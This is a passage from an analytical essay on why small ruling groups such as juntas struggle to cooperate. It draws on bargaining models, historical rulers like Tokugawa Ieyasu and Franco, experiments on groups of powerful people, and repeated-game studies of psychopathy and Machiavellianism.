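Suppose two rulers must divide the benefits of power, and either can fight for all of them. Each thinks he has a 65% chance of winning, and he would lose the equivalent of 10% of the benefits by fighting, whether or not he won. He therefore values a fight at 65% − 10% = 55% of the benefits and will refuse any smaller share. Two shares of 55% add up to 110%, so no division satisfies both rulers.

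If they both knew the true odds, which are even, each would value a fight at 40%. Any split that gave each of them at least 40% would then be better for both than fighting. In general, a peaceful division exists only if

first ruler's estimate of his own chance + second ruler's estimate of his own chance ≤ 100% + the two costs of fighting

James Fearon applied this kind of reasoning to states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

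A model can include a ruler's taste for risk by adding 15% of the prize to the value that a ruler who enjoys gambling places on a fight, and subtracting 15% for one who hates gambling.

| Each ruler's estimate of his own chance | Attitude to gambling | Smallest shares they accept | Divisions that satisfy both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | Indifferent | 40% and 40% | Any that gives each at least 40% |
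| 60% and 60% | Indifferent | 50% and 50% | Only an even split |
| 65% and 65% | Indifferent | 55% and 55% | None |
| 65% and 35% | Indifferent | 55% and 25% | Any that gives the first ruler 55% to 75% |
| 50% and 50% | Both enjoy it | 55% and 55% | None |
| 65% and 65% | Both hate it | 40% and 40% | Any that gives each at least 40% |

Overconfidence and a taste for risk can cause exactly the same deadlock, and caution can offset overconfidence. A ruler's confidence does no harm when his rival agrees about the odds, as in the row with 65% and 35%, where the weaker ruler accepts a small share because he knows he would probably lose.

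Equally strong rulers, however many there are, cannot reach a deal once each overestimates his chance of winning a fight by more than the damage it would do him, measured as a share of the prize. When fighting is ruinous, they can still agree despite large overestimates. But if a quick arrest would do each ruler damage worth only 2% of the prize, an overestimate of three percentage points is enough to prevent a deal.

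If two of the lucky and skilled plotters from the earlier example came to share power, and each gave himself a 73% chance of beating the other, each would demand 63%. Those demands add up to more than 100%, so the two would fight, and the winner would then have four victories. Two survivors who had reasoned carefully and gave themselves a 54% chance would each demand only 44%, so they could reach an agreement.

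The two rulers' estimates cannot both be right, but comparing them is unlikely to settle the disagreement. Each ruler gains by exaggerating his strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other. A ruler would be more convincing if he showed his partner where his guards are actually posted, but this would also tell the partner where to attack.

Rulers with accurate beliefs may still fight. If whoever strikes first wins 70% of the time, each ruler can expect 60% of the total from a surprise attack, and no division of power can give both that much. Rulers who strongly dislike risk would accept 45% each, so personality could still determine whether they fight. The calculation also assumes that rulers can divide power as finely as they like, which may not be true of the top job.

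### Rulers who waited

Some of the most successful rulers were cautious for most of their careers. Tokugawa Ieyasu was an ally of the Japanese warlord Oda Nobunaga. After Nobunaga died in 1582, Ieyasu fought Nobunaga's successor, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, to a standstill, but chose to submit to him. He later kept his army out of Hideyoshi's disastrous invasions of Korea. He made his bid for supremacy only after Hideyoshi died in 1598, and his family ruled Japan until 1868.

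Francisco Franco hesitated so long before joining the Spanish generals' revolt of 1936 that his fellow plotters lost patience. In 1940 he asked Hitler for so much in return for joining the war that Spain stayed out. Mussolini, who had entered the war that summer, lost power in 1943, while Franco ruled until he died in 1975.

Franco and Ieyasu were usually cautious, but both took serious risks. Franco had made his name in Morocco by staying calm under fire, and Ieyasu staked everything on the battle of Sekigahara in 1600, where one of his enemy's commanders changed sides during the fighting. They seem to have picked their risks carefully, which a single score for risk-taking would not capture. They were also lucky. Two generals who might have led Spain instead of Franco died in separate plane crashes within a year of the revolt. Survivorship bias also affects stories about patience, since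 many cautious men must have waited for an opportunity that never came.

Still, these careers are hard to reconcile with the idea that only reckless people win. In a contest with many rounds, someone who gambles in every round is likely to lose eventually. A person who wins each gamble 75% of the time has only about a 10% chance of winning eight in a row, so a rival who can sit out four of the eight has a large advantage.

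Ieyasu was patient, but he was not a safe partner. In 1598 he swore to protect Hideyoshi's young heir, and in 1615, at 72, he destroyed him.

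## How powerful people behave among equals

Tokugawa Ieyasu may always have been ruthless enough to destroy Hideyoshi's heir. But by 1615, when he did so, he had been the most powerful man in Japan for about fifteen years, which may have made him less willing to tolerate a rival. If power itself makes people worse partners, even kind and modest people would be at risk once they ruled together, and choosing rulers of better character would solve only part of the problem.

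Most experiments on power cannot test this, because they pair a powerful person with subordinates or with strangers. According to a review by Feenstra and colleagues, researchers have largely neglected how powerful people treat one another. One exception is a set of studies by Angus Hildreth and Cameron Anderson at Berkeley. (Anderson also led the 14-year study of American workplaces.)

### Leaders designing a product together

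In *Failure at the top*, Hildreth and Anderson (2014) gave students power at random. Each leader worked with one subordinate, evaluated the subordinate's work and set their pay. In a control condition, students worked together as peers. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a version in which each leader and subordinate had five minutes to build a tower out of toothpicks and sweets. The researchers then regrouped the students in threes, leaders with leaders, subordinates with subordinates and peers with peers, and asked each group to design a new product. Independent judges rated the leader groups' ideas the least creative.

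The leaders were chosen at random, so they were probably no more selfish or domineering than anyone else at the start. Brief authority over one other student apparently made them worse at working together. They did worse than both the subordinates and the students who had been peers throughout, so the result can't be explained only by subordinates becoming more cooperative when they have a boss.

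*Powerful People Underperform When They Work Together* (Hildreth and Anderson, 2016) reports that powerful participants did better than everyone else when they worked alone or on tasks that needed little coordination, so the leaders' poor results in groups were not due to lower ability. A ruling group might therefore work better if it gives each member a department and holds few meetings. But an army or a succession is hard to divide, and a member who runs the police without supervision is also building a base from which to attack the others.

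The leaders in the experiment lost their authority just before the group task began, so they may have worked badly together because they had been demoted. A general who joins a junta is not demoted in this way, since he keeps his troops, but joining a council of equals may still feel like a demotion to anyone used to command. In Quartz's *Powerful people are terrible at making decisions together*, Hildreth similarly says that top executives are used to instant obedience and find a meeting of peers uncertain.

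### Executives choosing a finance chief

Hildreth and Anderson also studied 158 managers of a large health-care company on a leadership retreat. They put the four most powerful in one group, the next four in another, and so on. Each group had to agree on which of four fictional candidates to recommend as chief financial officer. Of the groups of the most powerful executives, 46% reached agreement, compared with 86% of the groups of the least powerful. The World Economic Forum's *Why it's hard for leaders to work together* gives almost 90% for the least powerful groups, and Adventure Associates' *Why Powerful People Have Trouble Collaborating* gives 41% and 88%, figures that may come from a different experiment.

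The gap is large, but the number of groups was small. In fours, 158 managers make about 39 groups, or roughly 13 at each of three levels of power. The percentages would fit 6 agreements among 13 top groups and 12 among 14 bottom groups. If rank made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about 5% of the time, and if just one more top group had agreed, the figure would be about 10%. (This comparison ignores the groups in the middle, which the researchers could also use.)

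Executives also differ from their subordinates in ways other than power. For example, extraverts gained more power in the workplace study, and a group of four extraverts might find it harder to agree whatever their jobs. To rule out this selection effect, Hildreth and Anderson randomly assigned power to students, then gave them a difficult negotiation. Groups of powerful students were again less likely to reach agreement, so personality cannot be the whole explanation.

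A ruling group has to agree on many things, so a lower chance of agreement on each one compounds. If groups faced three such decisions, and their chance of agreeing was independent each time, the top executives would agree on all three about 10% of the time and the lowest-ranked about 64%. Real groups can adjourn and try again. The experiments also measured only poor teamwork, such as failing to agree on a fictional finance chief, and a group can work badly for years without its members turning on each other, for example by having a colleague arrested.

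### Status fights, lost focus and withheld information

Hildreth and Anderson filmed the groups to see what went wrong. The powerful groups fought more over status, meaning who should make the decisions, whose opinion should count most and who deserved the most respect. These quarrels are hard to settle because only one person can rank first, whereas three rulers can divide a treasury in a way that satisfies them all.

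The more powerful teams also concentrated less on the task. Hildreth told Vedantam (2016), in *Why A Group's Power Dynamics Interferes With Collaboration*, that they talked about other things and competed for position. They withheld information too, including some of what they knew about their own candidates. Hildreth and Anderson suggest that leaders may keep quiet because they fear losing face if colleagues judge their ideas harshly. In a junta, a general might hide unrest in his district because it makes him look weak, even if he didn't mean to cheat his colleagues, and they would hear of it only when the revolt had spread.

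The evidence that these three problems caused the failures is weaker than the evidence that power did. The researchers assigned power at random, but they only observed the quarrels, the distraction and the silence. A group may quarrel because it is deadlocked, rather than the other way around, and statistical adjustment cannot fully separate the two possibilities.

*When those who know do share* reports five experiments, including two large replications, on whether power makes group members selfishly keep useful information to themselves. Together, they gave no evidence that it does. These experiments concerned high and low power within groups, though, while Hildreth and Anderson put several leaders together. Powerful people may be willing to share information in general but reluctant to share it with a rival.

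Most suggested remedies are meant to draw attention away from status. Vedantam mentions the diplomatic practice of having lower-ranked officials draft an agreement before their superiors meet. Hildreth proposes giving each leader time in the spotlight at the start. In Stanford Social Innovation Review, the management scholar Nathanael Fast recommends reminding the group often of a shared goal, though he admits this advice is untested. All of these suggestions assume that the leaders want to work together and are just bad at it.

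### Teams with too many stars

Groysberg, Polzer and Elfenbein (2011), in *Too Many Cooks Spoil the Broth*, studied teams of Wall Street analysts, who had careers and a good deal of money at stake. They defined stars as analysts whom investors rated among the best in the business. Up to a point, teams with more stars did better, even after allowing for how good each analyst was. Beyond that point, additional stars helped less and less and eventually made the team worse. The pattern was especially strong when the stars specialised in a few industries.

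If the same is true of rulers, three generals may find it harder to work together than a general, a banker and a police chief, because generals have more reason to compete over who is the best soldier. However, the study is more about status than power, because investors admire star analysts but the analysts cannot give their colleagues orders. The usual statistical test for such a pattern can also mislead, because it fits an arch-shaped curve, which can turn downwards at the end even if the real benefit only levels off. The evidence that extra stars stop helping is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do harm.

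Banks also choose whom to hire, and a struggling bank might hire stars in the hope of recovering. Groysberg and his co-authors controlled for the firm's prestige and the department's size, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

### Trusting too little and assuming too much

Power may also affect how rulers judge each other's loyalty. In *Power Decreases Trust in Social Exchange* (2015), Schilke, Reimann and Cook varied how much people depended on their partner in an exchange. Those who depended less, and so had more power, trusted their partners less. If people judged purely by calculation, the weaker party would be the less trusting one, since he has more to fear from a partner who can easily do without him. The paper's explanation is that people who depend on someone hope he is kind, which makes them more inclined to believe it.

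By this reasoning, three plotters who need one another would have a motive to think well of each other, and they would lose it once each could manage alone. That would support the fourth premise of the four-step argument without assuming that the plotters are callous. This is an extrapolation, however, because the experiments compared stronger people with weaker ones, not people of equal strength. A ruler who trusts nobody may also respond only by doubling his guard, but his colleagues cannot easily tell whether the new guards are there to defend him or to arrest them.

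Brion and Anderson (2013), in *The Loss of Power*, found that powerful people erred in the opposite direction and were more likely to overestimate how strongly others felt allied to them. In further studies, in laboratories and real organisations, power-holders who made this mistake obtained fewer resources, were more often left out of alliances and tended to lose their power. In November 1990, Margaret Thatcher announced that she would fight on for the leadership of her party, then met her ministers one by one. Most of them told her that she would lose, and she later spoke of treachery.

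This kind of mistake is particularly dangerous in a group of three. Suppose two members fall out and the third will decide the fight by joining one of them. If each thinks there is a 70% chance that the third will join him, their estimates total 140%. That is above the 120% limit for a peaceful deal in the earlier example of two rulers, so if the costs of fighting are the same, these two would fight. The third member could prevent this by announcing whom he would support, but he may prefer to keep them both competing for his support.

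A person could make both errors if he thinks his colleagues are fond of him but still won't trust them with anything valuable. Different methods may also explain the two results. If illusions about allies make people lose power, rulers who have lasted for decades should have fewer such illusions than rulers who have just taken over.

### Hubris syndrome

David Owen, a doctor and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed that power can cause something like an illness. In *Hubris Syndrome: An Acquired Personality Disorder?* (2009), they listed 14 signs, including contempt for advice, a belief that God or history will vindicate one's decisions, and use of the royal "we". To meet their definition, a leader had to show at least three signs, including one of the five that are not part of any established personality disorder. They thought the syndrome appears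 after someone gains power and usually fades after they lose it. They judged that David Lloyd George and Margaret Thatcher had it.

Hubris syndrome is a proposed diagnosis that psychiatrists have not adopted. Owen and Davidson worked from biographies and public records of American presidents and British prime ministers, and they already knew how each career had ended. Owen had also led a party that fought elections against Thatcher. Half of the 14 signs overlap with narcissistic personality disorder, so it is hard to say which leaders acquired them in office and which already had them. The signs fade after leaders leave office, but this is only weak evidence of recovery, because a former prime minister has fewer advisers and so fewer chances to ignore advice.

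In a better test, observers would rate the same leaders from speeches and letters written before, during and after their time in office, without knowing when each was written. If the proposal is right, a ruling group's early years could be misleading, because a colleague who listened to advice when the group took power might have stopped listening ten years later.

### Failed replications and small stakes

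Research on the psychology of power has a mixed record of replication. The best-known finding that failed to replicate is that power poses lead to risk-taking. In 2006, Galinsky and his colleagues reported that thinking about having power made people worse at taking another person's perspective. When laboratories at about 20 universities repeated one of these experiments for Many Labs 3, they found almost no effect. In 2012, Burgmer and Englich reported that feeling powerful improved people's golf putting and dart throwing by about 0.7 standard deviations. The confidence interval for golf was wide, from 0.03 to 1.38, and later replications found little or no effect. This weakens the case that power improves individual performance.

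In many of these experiments, participants only remembered or imagined having power. Hildreth and Anderson gave participants real authority over another person's pay and found similar results in executives, so their findings may be more reliable. The exact figures still deserve little weight until other researchers repeat the experiments.

The stakes were also tiny. The best student group could win a prize worth $100, so if 30 groups had competed, a member of an average group could have expected to win about a dollar. Rulers who faced civil war if they failed to agree would surely try harder to agree, but they would also have more to gain from defeating the others. The leaders in the study quarrelled over status even though the prize went to the whole group and no student could earn more by defeating a partner. Rulers have these quarrels as well as real conflicts of interest.

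Most of the students had no history together and would part soon afterwards, so they had little time to form a hierarchy and little reason to protect a relationship. The experiment with executives partly addresses this objection because they worked for the same company and would continue to. The organisational psychologist Lindred Greer, writing for Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014), thinks that most companies underestimate how much damage powerful people do when they have to share a team. But executives who fail to agree in a role-play face no consequences at work, so the experiment does not show how they would behave if a colleague could punish them for being difficult.

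### Whether an agreed ranking helps

If powerful people fail mainly because they fight over status, settling the ranking in advance should help. *Hierarchy and Its Discontents* reports that when members of a group disagree about status, they contribute less and the group does worse. Tost, Gino and Larrick, in *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, cite research in which hierarchy improved coordination and cooperation. In their own experiments, however, leaders who felt powerful talked too much and their teams did worse, but only when the leader held a formal position, because the others then let him dominate. (Journals have retracted several other papers by Gino over concerns about their data.) A recognised chairman might therefore prevent a fight for first place but also discourage his colleagues from telling him useful things.

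Respect may affect how powerful people behave as much as rank does. *Taming the Lion* argues that power makes people more aggressive but also tends to bring respect, which calms them. These opposite effects on conflict can cancel out, so a study that measures only their total effect may find none. People who have power over subordinates usually get some respect along with it, but a ruler among equals has to win respect from colleagues who want it for themselves.

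A ranking usually also means unequal power, which seems to harm teams more often than it helps them. According to *Why and how power disparity harm team performance*, meta-analyses find a negative effect overall, largely because unequal power leads to conflict. Tarakci, Greer and Groenen (2016) found that unequal power helped when it moved to whoever was most competent at the current task, and did harm when it stayed fixed. They showed this in a computer simulation, then found the same in groups of fraud investigators and in a laboratory. Few rulers would hand over command to whichever colleague best understood the current crisis. *A tale of two hierarchies* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that the effect of unequal power also depends on how unequal the members are in status.

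Greer and van Kleef (2010), in *Equality Versus Differentiation*, come closest to the case of a junta. They studied 42 work groups and 40 pairs of negotiators. Inequality made conflicts easier to resolve among people with little power, presumably because everyone knew who would give way, but harder to resolve among people with a lot of power, because it set off power struggles.

If this holds for rulers, three generals with equal armies would settle their disputes more easily than three with unequal ones. They could still agree on who chairs meetings, or take turns. Keeping the armies equal would be difficult, since each general could gain by secretly recruiting more men.

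## How people with dark traits cooperate in repeated games

Two generals who agree to keep their armies equal could each gain, every month, by secretly recruiting more men. But if both do, they pay for larger armies and neither is safer. Economists call this a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The third premise of the four-step argument, that dominant, callous and risk-prone people cooperate badly with one another, is largely a claim about how such people play games like this.

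### When cheating does not pay

Suppose each general gets 3 points in a month when both keep the agreement and 1 point when both cheat. If only one cheats, he gets 5 and his partner gets 0. Once either general cheats, both cheat in every later month. A general who cheats therefore gains 2 points that month (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 points in every later month (1 instead of 3).

How much the later months matter depends on the weight he gives to the next month compared with this one. If the weight is w, the month after next counts for w², the one after that for w³, and so on, which adds up to w ÷ (1 − w). At a weight of 0.5 the sum is exactly 1, so the future losses equal the immediate gain. In general, cooperation lasts only if each side's weight is at least

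(payoff from cheating a trusting partner − payoff when both cooperate) ÷ (payoff from cheating a trusting partner − payoff when both cheat)

which here is (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5.

The generals can cooperate for decades even though each counts only his own points, as a thoroughly callous man would.

Cooperation is harder to sustain when partners want each other to do badly. If each general subtracts half of the other's payoff from his own, as a spiteful person might, mutual cooperation is worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 points to him, and mutual cheating is worth 0.5. Cheating a trusting partner is still worth 5, because the partner gets nothing. The threshold rises to (5 − 1.5) ÷ (5 − 0.5), or about 0.78.

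| What each player does with the other's payoff | Value when both cooperate | Value of cheating a trusting partner | Value when both cheat | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a quarter of it to his own | 3.75 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.33 |
| Ignores it | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Subtracts a quarter of it | 2.25 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Subtracts half of it | 1.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Subtracts three quarters of it | 0.75 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
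| Subtracts all of it | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.00 |

Cooperation is never worthwhile for a fully spiteful player, who cares only about the gap between his own payoff and his partner's. That gap is zero whether both cooperate or both cheat, so he loses nothing when cooperation ends. A man can reach this point without malice, by caring more about being first than about how much he has. Hildreth and Anderson's executives, who quarrelled over status, may have partly shared this preference. By this reasoning, a ruler who only wants to be rich and safe is a better partner than one who has to be ahead of others.

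Even a patient player may not cooperate if he doubts his partner. Suppose a general values next month's points at 0.8 times this month's, and thinks his partner will either cheat from the start or cooperate until somebody cheats. If he cares only about his own points, he should try cooperating if he sees at least a 14% chance that his partner will too. If he also subtracts half of his partner's points from his own, he needs to be about 86% sure, because being cheated bothers him more and cooperation is worth less to him.

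Dark traits may also make people less trusting. *Brain wave monitoring reveals how psychopathic traits disrupt trust and reward* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which people with high psychopathy scores were less likely to trust strangers.

### Impulsive partners

The weight a player gives to the next round combines his patience with the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose a general values a point next month at 95% of a point today and thinks the partnership has a 90% chance of lasting that long. He gives next month a weight of 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. An impulsive general who sees the same 90% chance might value next month's point at only 55% of today's. His weight is 0.55 × 0.9, just under the threshold of 0.5, so he cheats. A patient partner cannot save the agreement, because both players have to meet the threshold.

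Frequent inspections can partly make up for impatience. Suppose a man values next year's benefits at 60% of this year's. If his partner would discover his secret recruiting within a month, he weighs this month's benefits against next month's, which he values at about 96% of this month's. If discovery would take two years, he values the later benefits at only 36% of today's. Regular meetings like those Svolik describes could therefore help a ruling group with an impatient member, provided that the meetings reveal cheating.

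### What the pooled experiments found

Thielmann and colleagues pooled 770 studies with more than 150,000 participants, which yielded 3,523 correlations between personality and prosocial behaviour. Over half of these correlations were unpublished at the time, so journals' usual preference for striking results probably had little effect on the pooled results.

The table gives the correlations for all six games together and for some of them separately. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept it. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse, and then both get nothing. The last column covers the prisoner's dilemma and two similar games for larger groups.

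| Trait | All games | Dictator game | Making the offer in the ultimatum game | Prisoner's dilemma and similar games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Psychopathy | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.05 | −0.13 |
| Narcissism | −0.11 | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Sadism | −0.18 | too few studies | too few studies | −0.04 |
| Desire for power | −0.09 | −0.16 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
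| Honesty-Humility | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Agreeableness (Big Five) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The strongest correlation for any of the 51 traits, 0.26, was for social value orientation, which is the weight people give to other people's payoffs. This is close to the quantity that varies in the table on spite, so the theory seems to have picked out something important. (Researchers usually measure it by asking people to divide hypothetical sums of money, which is almost a game in itself, so some of the correlation is circular.)

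The dark traits have modest effects. If Machiavellianism and prosocial behaviour both follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.16 means that about 45% of people with above-average Machiavellianism are in the more prosocial half of players, compared with 55% of people below average. The relative difference grows when a pact needs several people. If three partners behave independently, the chance that all three are in the more prosocial half is about 9% if they are all above average in Machiavellianism and 17% if they are all below.

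The correlation for sadism across all games comes from only eight samples. In the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, the correlation was close to zero. In theory, spite does the most damage to lasting cooperation, but researchers have hardly tested sadists in games that would show this damage.

Thielmann and colleagues found that Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy were more strongly linked to selfish behaviour when decisions were hypothetical than when they involved real money. They found this difference for almost no other traits, and not for Honesty-Humility or altruism. Perhaps some people enjoy describing themselves as ruthless, in questionnaires and imaginary games alike, but behave more normally when ruthlessness could lose them money.

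Machiavellian and competitive people differed most from others in games where cheating brought relatively little gain. This may be because most people cooperate when the temptation is small, while those who want to beat their partner still cheat. If so, the main problem with such partners is competitiveness rather than greed.

Impulsiveness mattered much less than the theory suggests. Across all games, prosocial behaviour correlated at −0.05 with impulsiveness and 0.03 with self-control. Neither trait clearly mattered more in repeated games than in one-off ones, but only four samples for each trait came from repeated games. Laboratory games are also a poor test of impatience. Participants usually receive all their money at the end of the session, so an impatient player can't get it sooner by cheating in an early round. A ruler, by contrast, may wait years for the benefits of keeping a bargain.

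Thielmann and colleagues found that psychopathy had a larger effect in repeated games than in one-off ones, after controlling for how much players could gain by cheating. If callous people cheated only when they did not expect to meet again, the effect should have been smaller in repeated games. The finding rests on at most six samples of repeated games, so it may not hold up.

### Games against a computer

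Much of the work on psychopathy in repeated games pairs people with a computer, so that everyone faces the same opponent. The mathematician Martina Testori co-wrote *When do psychopathic traits affect cooperative behaviour?* (2019), in which 314 people played 15 rounds online against a computer that kept cooperating until a player had cheated twice in a row.

The researchers measured three parts of psychopathy. Meanness and boldness had no clear effect. People with more disinhibition, meaning poor impulse control, were less likely to cooperate again right after a round in which they had cooperated, but disinhibition did not change how often they cooperated overall. The best predictor of overall cheating was a participant saying they had tried to make as much profit as possible.

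The disinhibited players' cheating may have been a good way to exploit a lenient partner rather than a sign of poor self-control. Because the computer did not retaliate against a single act of cheating, a player could cheat in every second round without ever triggering retaliation. Cheating a cooperative opponent earned 4 points and mutual cooperation earned 3, so alternating between them would average 3.5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

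The researchers told the players that their opponent was human, but 165 of the 314 did not believe it at all, and only 11 believed it completely. People may feel less need to punish or outdo a machine. The results also depended on the statistical method, since one that fitted the data poorly would have made several other traits look important.

A similar online experiment showed 192 players a smiling, neutral or frowning face after each of 30 rounds. The faces made no difference, even to people with high psychopathy scores. Players who thought their opponent was human were more likely to keep cooperating once they had started. Players with more fearless dominance, the calm and socially confident side of psychopathy, cooperated slightly less. More than half of the players had a pattern of play closest to cheating in every round, perhaps because the instructions encouraged them to earn as many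 points as they could.

### Groups and pairs of high scorers

The third premise is about how people with dark traits treat each other, so the most relevant experiments control who plays with whom. In *How group composition affects cooperation in fixed networks*, Testori, Hoyle and Eisenbarth (2019) measured psychopathy in students and then arranged 190 of them in small rings. In each of 50 rounds, a student could pay 20 points to give each of their two neighbours 60 points. Some groups had no students who scored high on psychopathy, while high scorers made up about a fifth of other groups and about half of the rest.

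Cooperation should have been easy in this game. If everyone cooperates, each player earns 120 points and spends 20 each round, a net gain of 100. A player who cheats earns 120 once and nothing afterwards if both neighbours then stop cooperating for good. The minimum discount factor needed to sustain cooperation is therefore (120 − 100) ÷ (120 − 0), or about 0.17, so even a very impatient player had reason to cooperate.

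Groups in which half the members were high scorers still cooperated less than groups with none. In Testori and colleagues' simplest statistical model, a typical player cooperated about 70% of the time in groups with no high scorers and about 49% in groups where half were high scorers. In groups where a fifth were high scorers, the rate was about 62%, which was not clearly different from the rate in groups with none.

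After the researchers controlled for group type, a player's own psychopathy score no longer had a clear effect. Low scorers in the mixed groups may have started cheating too, either in retaliation or because they expected others to cheat. If so, a ruling group could fail even if only some of its members were callous, because the others would learn to behave like them.

I would not put much weight on the exact size of this effect. There were only eight half-and-half groups and nine groups without high scorers, and no group consisted entirely of high scorers. The analysis allowed for differences between individuals but not for the influence of group members on each other. One early betrayal can spoil cooperation in a whole group, so 190 students playing in 23 groups provide less information than 190 playing separately.

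Balbuena, Kolla and Logan (2026), in *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*, gave a psychopathy questionnaire to 448 male students and recruited 31 from the top quarter of scores and 29 from the bottom quarter. Each man played 40 rounds against one partner for real money. Nine pairs had two high scorers, eight had two low scorers, and thirteen had one of each.

High scorers earned more against low scorers and less against each other, as the third premise predicts. But they did not cheat more often than low scorers, although Balbuena and colleagues had expected them to. The partner's last move had the clearest influence on whether a player cheated. The odds that a player would cheat were 2.3 times as high if the partner had just cheated.

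The payoffs help to explain how pairs can earn less without cheating much more. Mutual cooperation gave each man 2.5 points, mutual cheating gave each 1, and a cheater got 5 while his victim got 0. A pair therefore earned 5 points in total per round, or only 2 if both cheated. Two men who took turns cheating each other would have done as well as two who always cooperated. The average earnings of all 60 players imply that both men cheated in about 44% of rounds. Two people can end up cheating at the same time when they retaliate against each other and neither stops.

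Over the whole experiment, high scorers averaged 73 points and low scorers 74, so the high scorers' gains against trusting partners roughly cancelled out their losses against each other. A small ruling group gives its members fewer trusting partners to exploit, because membership is fixed and they get to know each other. Nine pairs is a very small sample, though. *Take the Money and Run*, a paper on psychopathy and trust, cites an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which pairs of high scorers were more likely than pairs of low scorers to end up cheating each other.

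### Cooperating while it pays

Some evidence suggests that people with dark traits can be reliable partners under the right conditions. The best example comes from correlations between personality and offers in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can refuse an offer and leave both players with nothing. Machiavellian people offered only slightly less than others in this game, but noticeably less when the recipient could not refuse. Honest people were more generous than others in both cases, but by a much smaller margin when the recipient could refuse. Fear of losing the deal seems to make Machiavellians behave almost like everyone else.

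This pattern is tentative because only six samples measured what Machiavellians offered in the ultimatum game. When Thielmann and colleagues tested the idea more broadly by adding people who had to trust a partner with their money, they found no clear difference between safe and risky situations for exploiting others.

Studies of one-off encounters have similar findings. Curry, Chesters and Viding (2011), in *The psychopath's dilemma*, found that people who scored high on the Machiavellian part of psychopathy cooperated less in one-off games. In *Investigating social-contextual determinants of cooperation in incarcerated violent offenders*, offenders with higher psychopathic traits cooperated less in single rounds, which the researchers saw as a strategy for profiting where cheating had no consequences. The paper also cites a study in which high-scoring students cheated when nothing suggested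 they would meet the other person again. Ellwood (2021), in *Subclinical psychopathy is associated with strategic social behavior*, reports a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which people with milder psychopathic traits also behaved strategically.

A Machiavellian who cooperates because he expects the partnership to last will stop when he no longer expects it to. A general who values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's should keep his agreement as long as he thinks the partnership has at least a 56% chance of surviving the year (0.56 × 0.9 is about 0.5, the threshold for cooperation in this example).

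Callous people may also help to keep others honest. Balbuena and colleagues argue that men with high psychopathy scores deter cheating by punishing it harshly. Harsher punishment does deter cheating better. In a monthly prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a one-month punishment deters only people who value the next month at least as much as this one. A two-month punishment deters anyone who values the next month at least 0.62 times as much as this one, and a permanent punishment lowers that threshold to 0.5.

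Permanent punishment allows a single mistake to end cooperation. If there is a 2% chance each month that somebody wrongly appears to have cheated, cooperation has about a 36% chance of lasting 50 months. False alarms may be more frequent for rulers who rely on rumours and informers. A partner who never forgives will eventually start a fight over cheating that didn't happen, though forgiving too readily invites exploitation.

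Balbuena and colleagues also ran computer tournaments in which successful strategies became more common and unsuccessful ones died out. They programmed some players to cheat about as often as the high scorers had and others about as often as the low scorers had. Both strategies died out against tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The strategy based on high scorers won when a less cooperative version of tit-for-tat took its place. A group with firm but forgiving members might contain a callous colleague better than a group of suspicious ones. However, the tournaments differed greatly from a real junta because the simulated players could not learn or form alliances.

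Intelligence may matter more than kindness for sustaining cooperation. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos formed groups that differed in intelligence, agreeableness or conscientiousness but were otherwise similar. More intelligent groups cooperated much more in the long run, especially in games where players had to weigh a quick gain against later losses. Agreeableness and conscientiousness affected cooperation only temporarily.

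This is a serious problem for the third premise. People who win a long struggle for power are probably better than average at thinking several moves ahead, and that ability could keep them cooperating even if they dislike each other. But intelligence sustains cooperation only when cooperating benefits them. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a competent vizier is dangerous because he can tell when treason will succeed.

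### How far this applies to dictators

Hardly any participants in these experiments resembled a dictator. Balbuena and colleagues' high scorers averaged about 66 on a scale from 26 to 104, almost exactly the middle. Testori and colleagues' students averaged more than two standard deviations below two earlier samples, so the high scorers in their experiment were high only compared with the other students.

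The stakes were just as modest. Balbuena and colleagues paid one cent per point, so a typical player earned about 74 cents from the game on top of a fixed $5. Few people would plot against a colleague or stay loyal to one for so little money.

Prisoners are a somewhat closer comparison because many have already broken serious rules. In *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates*, inmates cooperated 55% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. According to Balbuena and colleagues, inmates higher in psychopathy cooperated and reciprocated less and were more willing to take bribes. However, these inmates, like those in other research on psychopathy, had been caught.

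If the link in the pooled correlations stays the same for more extreme people, a man three standard deviations above average in psychopathy would be less prosocial than about 68% of people (0.16 × 3 is about half a standard deviation). He would be a worse partner than most, but others could still work with him. The real figure could be much higher if very callous people differ in kind from slightly callous ones, and no experiment has included enough very callous people to find out.

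Laboratory games also leave out the possibility that the victim never gets to retaliate. A ruler who has his partner arrested may take everything from then on. Suppose a general's betrayal has some chance of removing his partner for good, after which he gets 5 points every month. If it fails, both men cheat for ever and he gets 1. The weight he must give to the next month before he will cooperate is then

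0.5 ÷ (1 − chance that the betrayal removes his partner)

If the attempt has a 25% chance of success, the threshold is 0.67. At 50%, the threshold is 1, so even a perfectly patient man with no spite has no reason to keep the agreement. If a failed attempt left him with nothing instead of 1 point a month, the thresholds would fall to 0.53 and 0.80.

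## What small ruling groups did in history

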